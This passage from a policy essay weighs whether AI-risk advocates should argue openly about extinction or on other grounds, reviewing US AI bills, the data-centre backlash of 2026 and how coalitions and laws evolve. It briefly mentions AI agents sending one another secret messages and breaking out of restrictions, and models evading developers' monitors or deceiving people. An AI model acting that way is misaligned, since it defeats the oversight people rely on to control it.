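Newsom's objection to the size threshold suggests that he had misuse in mind. A small model trained on biology might help someone make a pathogen, so size is a poor guide to that danger. But for someone who fears superintelligence, the amount of computing power is one of the few warning signs available before training starts. Newsom mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction in his message, though it is a public justification and may leave out some of his reasons. He began it by noting that California is home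 to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, some of which had lobbied against the bill.

### Why the veto fits two opposite lessons

A friend of Soares who helped draft SB 1047 thinks a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares had advised the drafters to name extinction and demand rules strong enough to prevent it. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he cites Senator Ted Cruz's complaint that regulation would put America behind China, and Vance's complaint that it would protect established companies from newcomers. Soares concludes that politicians saw the bill as a dispute about an ordinary industry because it asked for too little to make the danger believable.

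A stronger bill gives companies more reason to fight it, but it may also convince legislators that its sponsors mean what they say about the danger. The drafter thinks the first effect is larger, and Soares thinks the second is. The drafter can therefore say that California's 2024 bill failed because it was too strong, while Soares can say that it was too weak. California tried only one version that year, so nobody saw what would have happened to a milder or bolder one. Soares concedes that the veto doesn't show which of them is right.

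Some details count against Soares's account. Cruz and Vance never had a vote on SB 1047, and the Californian legislators who did passed it by about three to one, so they evidently did not find its request too odd to support. Soares also understates the bill when he says it more or less required annual safety reports. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by thezvi, similarly describes the duties as mostly having a policy, publishing it and following it. But the bill would also have required companies to prepare a way to shut a model down before training it, and barred them from releasing a model they considered too risky.

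The drafter's view has a weakness too. A year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder bill that also used a size threshold. This suggests that the threshold was not his real objection, and that the burden on companies, or their opposition, had mattered more to him than his veto message implied.

By 2025 the friend had become less certain, saying that the endorsements for Yudkowsky and Soares's book were "slightly breaking" their model of what people in Washington would accept. The friend still wasn't sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder, because plain speaking that works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

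### Laws that make companies publish their plans

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics to advise on the most advanced models, and Wiener drew on their report for a new bill, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 is still based on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident could involve a model helping with a weapon, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The statute therefore covers loss of control, though its threshold for harm is far below extinction.

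The law's duties are lighter than those in SB 1047. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The plan must cover models that a company uses only internally, including the risk that they get around the company's oversight. The law does not require independent audits or a way to shut a model down, and it does not forbid releasing a dangerous model.

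California's SB 53 would limit the training of a dangerous system only if the company had already promised to limit it. Suppose a company promised in its plan to halt training if a model learned to evade its monitors, then carried on anyway. California could fine it up to $1 million for each violation. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so one fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The company could also change its promise, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

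New York's RAISE Act was stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after its sponsors agreed to remove the prohibition and bring the text close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

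Illinois's SB 315, the third of these laws, adds audits to the duty to publish. An audit can show outsiders whether a company followed its plan. Without audits, California has to learn this from the company or a whistleblower. An audit does not by itself stop a training run. Illinois legislators came to require audits through an argument about catastrophe, not the kind of campaign about jobs and children that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend.

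A bill with similar duties failed in Utah, even with a child-safety argument attached. HB 286, proposed by Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish a public safety plan and, for popular chatbots that minors might use, a child protection plan. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

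The White House's opposition makes it hard to tell how much the child protection plan helped. The plan may have won votes in committee, but the bill still failed.

### Laws about children

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, programs designed to act as a friend or partner. Its sponsor, Steve Padilla, argued for it by citing the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if users might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If they know a user is a child, they must also give a reminder every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep sexual content away from the child. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue. The law has been in force since January 2026.

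Legislators weakened this bill too. An earlier version would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards, a technique that keeps people coming back to slot machines.

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a children's chatbot bill co-sponsored by Common Sense Media. It would have kept companion chatbots away from children if the products were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that the bill could amount to a complete ban for minors. Although its cause was popular, the more demanding bill failed against opposition from technology companies, and Newsom again signed the milder one.

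Neither of these bills would affect the training of a dangerous system. A company could comply fully with SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to remind children to take breaks, and still train a superintelligence. This is Samin's complaint about narrow rules. But SB 243 does what Padilla wanted it to do, and there is no reason to think he was using children as a pretext. It shows what a sincere advocate for children can achieve, though someone with another aim might achieve less with the same argument.

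Congress has passed at least one law to address familiar harms. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. The CHAT Act, from Senator Jon Husted, would require a parent's consent before a minor could use one. None of the three regulates how companies train their most advanced models.

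A month before the GUARD Act, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, which would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems and would fine companies that refused to take part at least $1 million a day. According to Congress Docket, an unofficial summary, the programme would help Congress assess superintelligence, loss of human oversight and existential threats. Legisletter's *S. 2938* records no action after the bill's referral to committee in September 2025. If both bills came to a vote, they would allow an unusually fair comparison of the grounds, because the same senators introduced them a month apart.

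### A ban with the danger in its title

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the clearest case of direct advocacy in American legislation. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes Sanders as saying that AI companies are losing control of their technology, "with potentially cataclysmic results". Greg Casar, who introduced the bill in the House, said the most advanced AI was less regulated than the average food truck. In October Sanders called AI an existential threat in a column for The Atlantic, which Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026) summarises in Ukrainian. Much of the column is about technology billionaires who, he wrote, are prepared to see humans replaced. So even the most direct sponsor appeals to voters' anger at billionaires as well as their fear of AI.

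*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would restrain training. During the pause, companies could not train or modify systems above the 10²⁵ threshold, a tenth of the one in SB 1047 and SB 53. Afterwards, they would have to submit plans to the new federal department before development and get its approval before release. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

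The definitions would cover more than the title suggests. In the sponsors' summary, superintelligence includes any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which many researchers would call human-level AI. The bill would also ban "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Chatbots already on sale can mislead people, so what that clause banned would depend on how the department defined deception. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide how broad a system's abilities must be before the ban applies.

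The boldness of the proposed ban attracted some potential allies and put off others. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the current path. Someone who believes this might see little point in endorsing a reporting rule, as Soares would expect. But Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who also wants Congress to confront superintelligence, preferred "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban, as the drafter of SB 1047 would expect.

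Both versions were still in committee in December 2026 and will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January. Yassamin Ansari, an original House sponsor, wants the ban at the top of the Democratic agenda on the first day, according to The Standard. The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), which is enough to hold hearings and votes. However, a Trump administration executive order rules out mandatory licences for new models, and overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat supported the ban, its sponsors would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

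### Attempts to override the states

Federal law could pre-empt, or displace, some of these statutes. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous.

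The order also asked officials to draft a national law that would override state rules, but told them not to propose overriding state protections for children or state rules on data-centre infrastructure. Child safety and data centres are among the subjects that people who fear extinction raise when they argue for regulation on other grounds. The order made no such exemption for state laws on catastrophic risk.

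In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that some state AI laws are already invalid where they conflict with federal rules. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can override state law without Congress (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). None of these measures had become a statute by the end of November.

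Congress has come closest with the work of two House members, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their June draft, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to publish risk plans, undergo independent audits, report incidents and assess catastrophic risks. Obernolte said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the country ahead in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

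As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 consist mainly of such duties. The bill would leave protections for minors alone, so a law like SB 243 would probably survive. For people worried about extinction, this makes laws argued on catastrophic grounds less durable than laws argued on familiar grounds, unless the national standard is at least as strong as the state laws it replaces.

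Since the election, Trahan has been rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky both regard that process as the most likely route to superintelligence, so the bill has moved closer to addressing existential risk while still a draft. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of November. House Republicans still hoped to pass their summer AI bill before losing their majority, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

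Fiefia told a conference in December that states should keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This division would suit direct advocates only if Congress acted, because until it did nobody would be regulating catastrophic risk.

### The bills side by side

| Bill | Sponsors' main grounds | Main requirements | Status in December 2026 | Would it restrain dangerous training? |
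|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Weapons, cyberattacks, models acting alone | Shutdown capability, audits, no release if risk is unreasonable | Vetoed in 2024 | Partly |
| SB 53, California | Catastrophic risk, including loss of control | Published plans, incident reports | In force | Only if the company's own plan does |
| RAISE Act, New York | Catastrophic risk | Similar to SB 53, with faster reports | In force from January 2027 | Only if the company's own plan does |
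| SB 315, Illinois | Catastrophic risk | Transparency and audits | Enacted | Not directly |
| HB 286, Utah | Public safety and children | Published plans, incident reports | Failed; sponsor plans to return | Not directly |
| SB 243, California | Children and suicide | Warnings, breaks, crisis procedures | In force | No |
| AB 1064, California | Children | No companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm children | Vetoed in 2025 | No |
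| GUARD Act, Congress | Children | No AI companions for minors | Introduced in 2025 | No |
| FRONTIER Act, Congress | Catastrophic risk, one national standard | Plans, audits, incident reports | Under revision | Not directly |
| Sanders and Casar's ban, Congress | Loss of control, human survival | Pause on advanced training, permanent ban on superintelligence | In committee | Yes |

### What seven decisions can show

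Seven of these bills have been decided, all at the state level. Three of the four argued on catastrophic grounds became law, as did one of the two about children. The one that combined the two grounds failed. A bill argued on catastrophic grounds can therefore pass, but these numbers don't show that the argument helps.

What a bill requires seems to affect its chances of becoming law more than the grounds on which it is argued. SB 1047 and AB 1064 would each have let the state keep a product from some or all of its customers, and Newsom vetoed both. Of the five milder bills, only Utah's failed. But if four of the seven bills had been picked at random to pass, there would have been a one in seven chance that all four were milder ones. The outcomes also aren't independent, since New York rewrote its law to resemble California's. And knowing which bills passed can bias how they are sorted into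 mild and demanding.

The seven bills differed in too many other ways for anyone to work out how much each difference contributed to the outcomes. SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same sponsor and went to the same governor, but Anthropic endorsed only SB 53, and by then Newsom had spent a year taking advice from academics he had chosen. California, New York and Illinois are all Democratic states, whereas Utah's Republican senators had received a letter from a Republican White House.

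The strong form of Soares's argument is that a grave warning attached to a small request will fail because listeners sense something wrong. The record counts against this, because legislators in three states passed bills that combined the two. Soares could reply that the legislators saw a transparency rule for an ordinary industry and never took the danger seriously. If so, these laws will be hard to strengthen. Trahan's attempt to write recursive self-improvement into a bill about reporting and audits is an early test of that reply.

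The events of 2026 make that test harder to interpret. The drafters of SB 1047 were warning about things that had not happened, whereas Sanders could cite more than a thousand OpenAI agents that had sent one another secret messages and broken out of their restrictions. Coxon's resignation post had more than 110 million views within days, and a senior Anthropic researcher publicly put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. In November, more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. If Congress passes a stronger law in 2027, it will be very hard to tell how much of that success was due to the sponsors' arguments and how much to the attack on Hugging Face.

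## Whether coalitions built on other grounds last

People who support a law for different reasons may split once some of them get what they want. If an advocate wins ranchers over to an AI law by talking about water, for example, the ranchers may stop supporting it once their water is safe. In 2026 the campaign against data centres grew large enough to provide some evidence of whether this happens.

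### Why allies part

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, describes an alliance between two groups that wanted the law to forbid the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists also gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it. The two groups never had to agree about alcohol, but their alliance would have ended as soon as the Baptists asked the sheriff to raid the bootleggers' stills.

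Some businesses also stand to profit from limits on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which advises developers and investors, says that where new limits slow construction, existing data centres will face less competition and may command higher rents. Their owners therefore have a reason to keep the limits, but no reason to want less AI.

In the advocacy coalition framework, which the political scientist Paul Sabatier developed from the late 1980s, people's core beliefs include their basic values and their view of how serious a problem is and what causes it. Their secondary beliefs concern details, such as where to set a size limit. People change secondary beliefs fairly easily but rarely change core beliefs, so Sabatier expected coalitions to outlast a single law when their members share core beliefs about the policy field. Ben and a rancher agree that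 the state should cap data centres, which is a secondary belief. They disagree about the problem, because the rancher worries about a falling water table and Ben about an AI that nobody can control.

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines what happens to reforms after they pass. Congress passed the Tax Reform Act of 1986 with support from both parties, closing many loopholes in exchange for lower rates, but later Congresses opened new ones. Airline deregulation, passed in 1978, lasted much better. Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares and routes, new airlines entered the market, and the old ones rebuilt their networks to compete, so few companies soon wanted to go back. Patashnik concluded that a reform survives if it breaks up the institutions its opponents relied on and people then invest in the new arrangement.

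By that standard, a temporary pause on data centres is fragile, because developers wait for it to end. A rule requiring independent audits should last longer, since it creates auditors whose income depends on it.

### How large the data-centre coalition is

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). That was roughly as much as in all of 2025. The number of active groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same quarter (Fortune, 2026). Growth slowed in the second quarter, for which *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) gives 45 projects and 843 groups. The dollar figures are the value of whole projects, including some that residents only delayed, so they overstate how much construction the campaigners prevented.

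The members of the coalition against data centers have little in common politically. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026) describes conservative ranchers and farmers working with left-leaning environmental groups because both worry about drought, pollution and the loss of farmland. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the national campaign to Black-led groups in Memphis that objected to pollution from a site owned by Elon Musk's xAI and to the lack of public oversight.

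More than 500 local jurisdictions had approved pauses or bans on data centres before the November elections (Truthout, *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser*, 2026). Voters then approved restrictions in 44 of the 45 local referendums with complete counts, according to one firm's tally (Associated Press, *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*), or 40 of 41 according to other trackers. About 266,000 people voted on these measures, and 77% of them favoured limits (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*). Citizens had started more than half of the measures, so the referendums mostly took place where opposition was already organised. But in a national Associated Press poll, about three-quarters of voters also said they would oppose a data centre in their community.

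The Associated Press had called 34 governors' races. Of the winners, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported a ban or moratorium. Slade and colleagues, who write for a progressive outlet, count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had campaigned for a federal moratorium.

The number of votes the issue moved is harder to estimate. About a quarter of voters called AI data centres crucial to their choice for Congress, far fewer than said the same of corruption or the cost of living. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favourable to AI. But many Republicans had such records, so several of them would probably have lost anyway in a bad election for the party.

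Data centres also divide the parties in Congress more than they divide voters. Newsweek scored members from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic). On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, while the parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Most Republican voters would oppose a data centre in their own area, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Those voters still mostly chose Republican candidates, so Republican legislators can probably resist limits for some time before losing their seats over it.

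### When each moratorium ends

On 14 July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide pause on new data centres, citing utility bills, water and noise. It covers data centres that use 50 megawatts or more and lasts up to a year, ending once the state has finished writing its environmental standards, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium* (2026). Companies that can afford the state's conditions can then build. Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026), a hostile account, lists what they may have to pay for, including grid improvements, new clean power, and a community fund that could support childcare or schools.

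Even these modest aims divided people who might otherwise have been allies. Hochul promised wage standards and local hiring, but a plumbers' and pipefitters' union complained that the pause would kill "good-paying union jobs", according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, objecting that it would block a project in a town that had struggled since its mill closed, according to The News Minute's *New York imposes a one year data center moratorium as concerns grow*. An advocate who campaigns on jobs in one state and against data centres in another could easily find that the same union is an ally in the first campaign and an opponent in the second.

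Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had called his state the "epicenter of AI development" before he announced a pause in August 2026. Slade and colleagues describe it as a halt to new grid connections during an energy audit. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the advocacy group Public Citizen then found the state was still issuing some permits, and officials had to shut down an automatic system. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only", promised a real one, and beat him in November. Abbott had changed his position late and under pressure, so politicians like him may be unreliable allies.

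The sponsors of the federal proposal combine existential risk with other concerns. In 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. Sanders called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race", according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, Ocasio-Cortez spoke of surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills. Sanders had already said in a February statement from his office that environmental damage was not the only reason for a moratorium, and warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs.

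The halt would last until Congress passed laws meeting several conditions. Gizmodo lists government approval of AI systems before release, protection against higher electricity prices and climate damage, measures to prevent job losses, and a share for the public in AI's profits. Hochul's order ends the pause once the local problems are solved, but under the federal bill, a company that solved the water and power problems would still have to wait for the rules on AI systems. That makes it harder for companies to break up the coalition by satisfying one group at a time, though Congress could repeal the halt without meeting any of the conditions if support for it faded.

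The bill is mixed advocacy, and it attracted mostly Democrats. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's House office named nine cosponsors, all from her party. After the elections, Josh Hawley became the most senior Republican to support a national moratorium, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026).

### If operators brought their own power and water

Suppose that every new data centre generated its own electricity, and cooled its computers without drawing on local water. The members of the coalition would then have different reasons to stay or leave:

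| Member | Main worry | What could satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| Households | Electricity bills | Operators pay for their own power |
| Ranchers and farmers | Water and farmland | Cooling that needs little water, on land nobody farms |
| Climate groups | Emissions | Clean power |
| Neighbours | Noise, dirty air, no say in the decision | A better site, or a local vote |
| People who fear superintelligence | An AI that nobody can control | None of these |

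Households would probably leave the coalition first. Several local measures apply only to data centres above a certain electrical demand, often 25 megawatts, and the National Law Review suggests that developers could address such concerns by funding their own infrastructure or generating power on site. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). The ban is durable because only another public vote can reverse it, but a vast data centre with a closed cooling system could comply as soon as it opened.

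Solving one problem may also create another, because operators who want power quickly often burn gas, and Uko reports that their private gas plants have become a grievance. Climate groups would have no reason to accept those plants as a solution. Pollex (2026), in *AI Usage and Attitudes in the Climate Movement*, urges them to join data-centre campaigns, partly because utilities are building power plants and postponing the closure of coal plants to meet demand. Pollex also sees a chance to organise across class and race, which is a reason to stay in the coalition however data centres are cooled.

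Some people who oppose data centres may object to AI itself. CBS found that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose local data centres, while those who expect it to help society are more open to them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent people's fear of being replaced as well as rising energy prices. If he is right, lower electricity bills won't win over every opponent. But the CBS poll, taken at one moment, can't show whether people oppose data centres because they dislike AI or came to dislike AI after a data centre was planned nearby.

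Operators have begun to make offers to local communities. In the week of the elections, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked governments for clear rules. Such offers cost companies money, but far less than a ban on training larger systems would, so advocates of that ban should expect the offers to be generous.

### Whether the computers go somewhere else

A cancelled data centre slows AI down only if the company doesn't quickly build the same capacity elsewhere. Suppose campaigners stop ten large sites, and companies replace seven of them in other states a year later. The country then has three fewer sites than planned, and the other seven are a year late. If companies replace all ten within a month, the campaign has hardly slowed AI, though it has protected the aquifers at the original sites.

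Digital Realty, which runs data centres, told Reuters that New York's pause would probably push investment out of the state. Operators have an interest in saying so, because governors don't want to lose jobs to neighbouring states. But analysts without that interest also expect projects to move, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, and they add that slower construction in the United States need not mean weaker demand for computing. Morgan Stanley expects the country to split into states that accept data centres and states that don't. New York was never a favourite location for the largest data centres. Texas matters much more because it accounts for about a quarter of the American capacity due by 2030, so Hinojosa could cause real delay if she imposes the moratorium she has promised.

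Even a real shortage of computing might not slow the most dangerous work. Prices would rise, and the companies training the largest models could outbid smaller customers. Hospitals, start-ups and universities would then run short before a project to build superintelligence did. A national moratorium would prevent moves between states, but it would still leave the workarounds that Leahy and Alfour describe, such as using existing data centres and sites abroad.

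After a year of record local opposition, five technology companies were still spending more than ever on American data centres. They plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, according to Levy. The value of the blocked projects can't simply be subtracted from that total, because some of them would have taken years to build.

### Should AI safety groups join?

People who work on AI safety disagree about this coalition. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, who thinks the movement could learn from climate campaigners, who brought together people who cared about traffic fumes and people who cared about the distant future. She says this worked because they all wanted to slow and reverse global warming. In Sabatier's terms, they shared a core belief. Rogers is unsure whether striking screenwriters, the neighbours of a data centre and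 people who fear superintelligence could agree on such an aim, but suggests that regular meetings might help them find one.

Social Change Lab is more hopeful in *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence. It wants campaigners to tell stories that connect these grievances, for instance by linking a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition to insiders' warnings about existential risk. The common theme would be that the public should set the rules for AI. People could accept that without thinking extinction likely, so it might hold more of them together than fear of extinction would.

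Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, expects the opposite. He thinks a mass movement would fall for simple slogans and unworkable proposals, and would make serious organisations look like cranks by association. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, fears that poorly informed people would outnumber the rest, and gives the water use of data centres as an example. Ben's new allies might repeat claims about water that he knows to be wrong, and he would then have to correct them or share the blame.

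PauseAI's American branch has found a compromise. Felix De Simone, its organising director, says it welcomes people with any concern about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. A rancher can join if he supports a pause on advanced AI, whatever his reason. This rule keeps out people who would be satisfied with better cooling in data centres, and everyone else knows what they are joining. It also makes the group smaller than a coalition against data centres would be. Some people who strongly object to AI's present harms refuse to join any movement about extinction, because they think its arguments are wrong and help companies advertise their products.

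### Whether allies come to fear extinction

Advocates who recruit people over other issues, such as copyright or jobs, often hope that these allies will meet people worried about superintelligence, hear their reasons, and come to share their concern. One organiser at PauseAI's international group believed this would happen, and compared it to people who become vegan for the environment and later accept the moral case about animals. The organiser gave up the idea after about a year.

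Recruitment was much harder than expected. The organisers of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with about 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Several media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The PauseAI organiser now wants the group to emphasise the risk of extinction in everything it does. When PauseAI protested that Google DeepMind had broken its safety commitments, for example, the protesters' signs and speeches gave that risk as a main reason to care.

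This experience is weak evidence about whether people recruited on other grounds change their beliefs, because PauseAI never won over enough artists to find out what they would believe a year later. The argument may not have caused the failure, since a post shared in someone else's group rarely recruits anybody. But the experience counts against the assumption that arguing on other grounds makes recruitment easy. A group known for its views on extinction may look like an outsider when it starts talking about copyright, and artists already have unions and lawyers.

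The comparison with veganism has some support. Fox and Ward (2008), in *Health, Ethics and Environment*, questioned 33 vegetarians on an internet message board and found that people often began with one reason, commonly health, and added others over time. However, only one participant had become vegetarian mainly for the environment, so the study offers little evidence about the conversion the organiser had in mind. It also missed people who had gone back to eating meat, since they are unlikely to use a vegetarian message board. Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *Differences Between Health and Ethical Vegetarians*, found that people with ethical reasons held their convictions more strongly and had kept to the diet longer than those with health reasons.

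Vegetarians also act on their belief at every meal, which may help them adopt new reasons for it. But ranchers who have stopped a data centre need not think about AI again.

Ziad Munson's *The Making of Pro-Life Activists* (2008) gives stronger evidence that people can join a movement first and adopt its central belief later. It draws on interviews with American campaigners against abortion. Many had held weak or mixed views when they first took part, and some had considered themselves pro-choice. A friend or fellow churchgoer invited them to an event, and they formed firm beliefs through working with the group.

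However, the activists Munson studied had joined groups that talked about abortion constantly. Members of a water campaign would hear about superintelligence only if somebody raised it, and Ben doesn't, so they could work with him for years without a chance to be converted. Ana could explain her fear to them, which makes mixed advocacy much more likely than silence to convert them.

No study appears to have followed people who joined an AI campaign on other grounds to see whether they came to fear extinction. Researchers could now do this fairly cheaply. More than 800 groups oppose data centres, and researchers could ask their members what worries them about AI, ask again a year later, and compare groups that had worked with AI safety campaigners with groups that hadn't. Pollex's survey of 152 climate advocates is a possible starting point. Of those who never use AI at work, 95% worried about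 its environmental effects and 85% about harm to communities and fairness. But the survey asked about the use of AI in climate organisations, so respondents had little reason to mention superintelligence.

### Laws that grew after they passed

Even if allies don't change their minds, the law they helped to pass might expand. Campaigners often cite Britain's Online Safety Act as an example. In 2017, at 14, Molly Russell killed herself after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm and suicide online. Her father campaigned for stronger rules, and in 2022 a coroner found that the negative effects of online content had contributed to her death. The Act, passed in 2023, went far beyond the content she had seen, giving platforms duties concerning terrorism, fraud and child sexual abuse, enforced by the regulator Ofcom.

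Ministers have continued to add to the UK's Online Safety Act. They can name new priority offences without passing another Act, and Ofcom can revise its codes of practice. In 2026 the government moved to bring AI chatbots under the law, after people had used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of others without their consent. It did so even though more than half a million people had signed a petition to repeal the Act. Child safety has supporters in every large party, and ministers don't want to have to justify reducing children's protection.

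The Act is a weaker precedent for expanding a narrow AI law than it first appears. The government had published a consultation on internet safety in October 2017, the month before Molly Russell died, and its detailed plan of 2019 already covered terrorism and child abuse. So most of the expansion happened before the law passed. Ministers also narrowed the plan in 2022 by dropping duties about content that was legal but harmful to adults. The later additions all concern what people see or do online. A chatbot that harms children is much closer to the Act's original purpose than a company secretly training a superintelligence, and Ofcom's power to revise its codes would not let it inspect that training.

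California's privacy law began as a law about personal data and now covers some uses of AI. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had collected enough signatures to put a strict privacy measure on the ballot. Legislators passed a milder law within about a week so that he would withdraw the measure. Two years later voters passed a second measure of his, which strengthened the law and created an agency to enforce it. The agency has since written rules about automated decisions on matters such as jobs and loans, though it narrowed them considerably after companies and Governor Newsom objected.

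Laws can weaken as they spread. About 20 other states have passed privacy laws, but most resemble Virginia's, which is less strict with companies. California's law expanded because Mactaggart still had money, a credible threat of another ballot measure, and the same aim as before. He had campaigned for privacy from the start, so nobody felt deceived when he asked for more of it.

Campaigners choose these examples because the laws grew. The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which protects records of what people watch, is a contrast. Congress passed it after a newspaper published a list of films that Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, had rented. In 2012 Congress amended the Act to make it easier for companies to get permission to share those records. By 2025 Congress had still not passed a general privacy law, although the Bork scandal would have been a good reason for one.

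The model in the section on arguments required about a 9.5% chance that a narrow AI law would later grow as strong as a direct one. The British and Californian cases are evidence that narrow laws can grow, and that they grow more easily if legislators have let a regulator extend them. But each law expanded towards a purpose that its original supporters already shared. Preventing extinction would be a new purpose for an AI law about children or water.

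### Supporters of a ban on superintelligence

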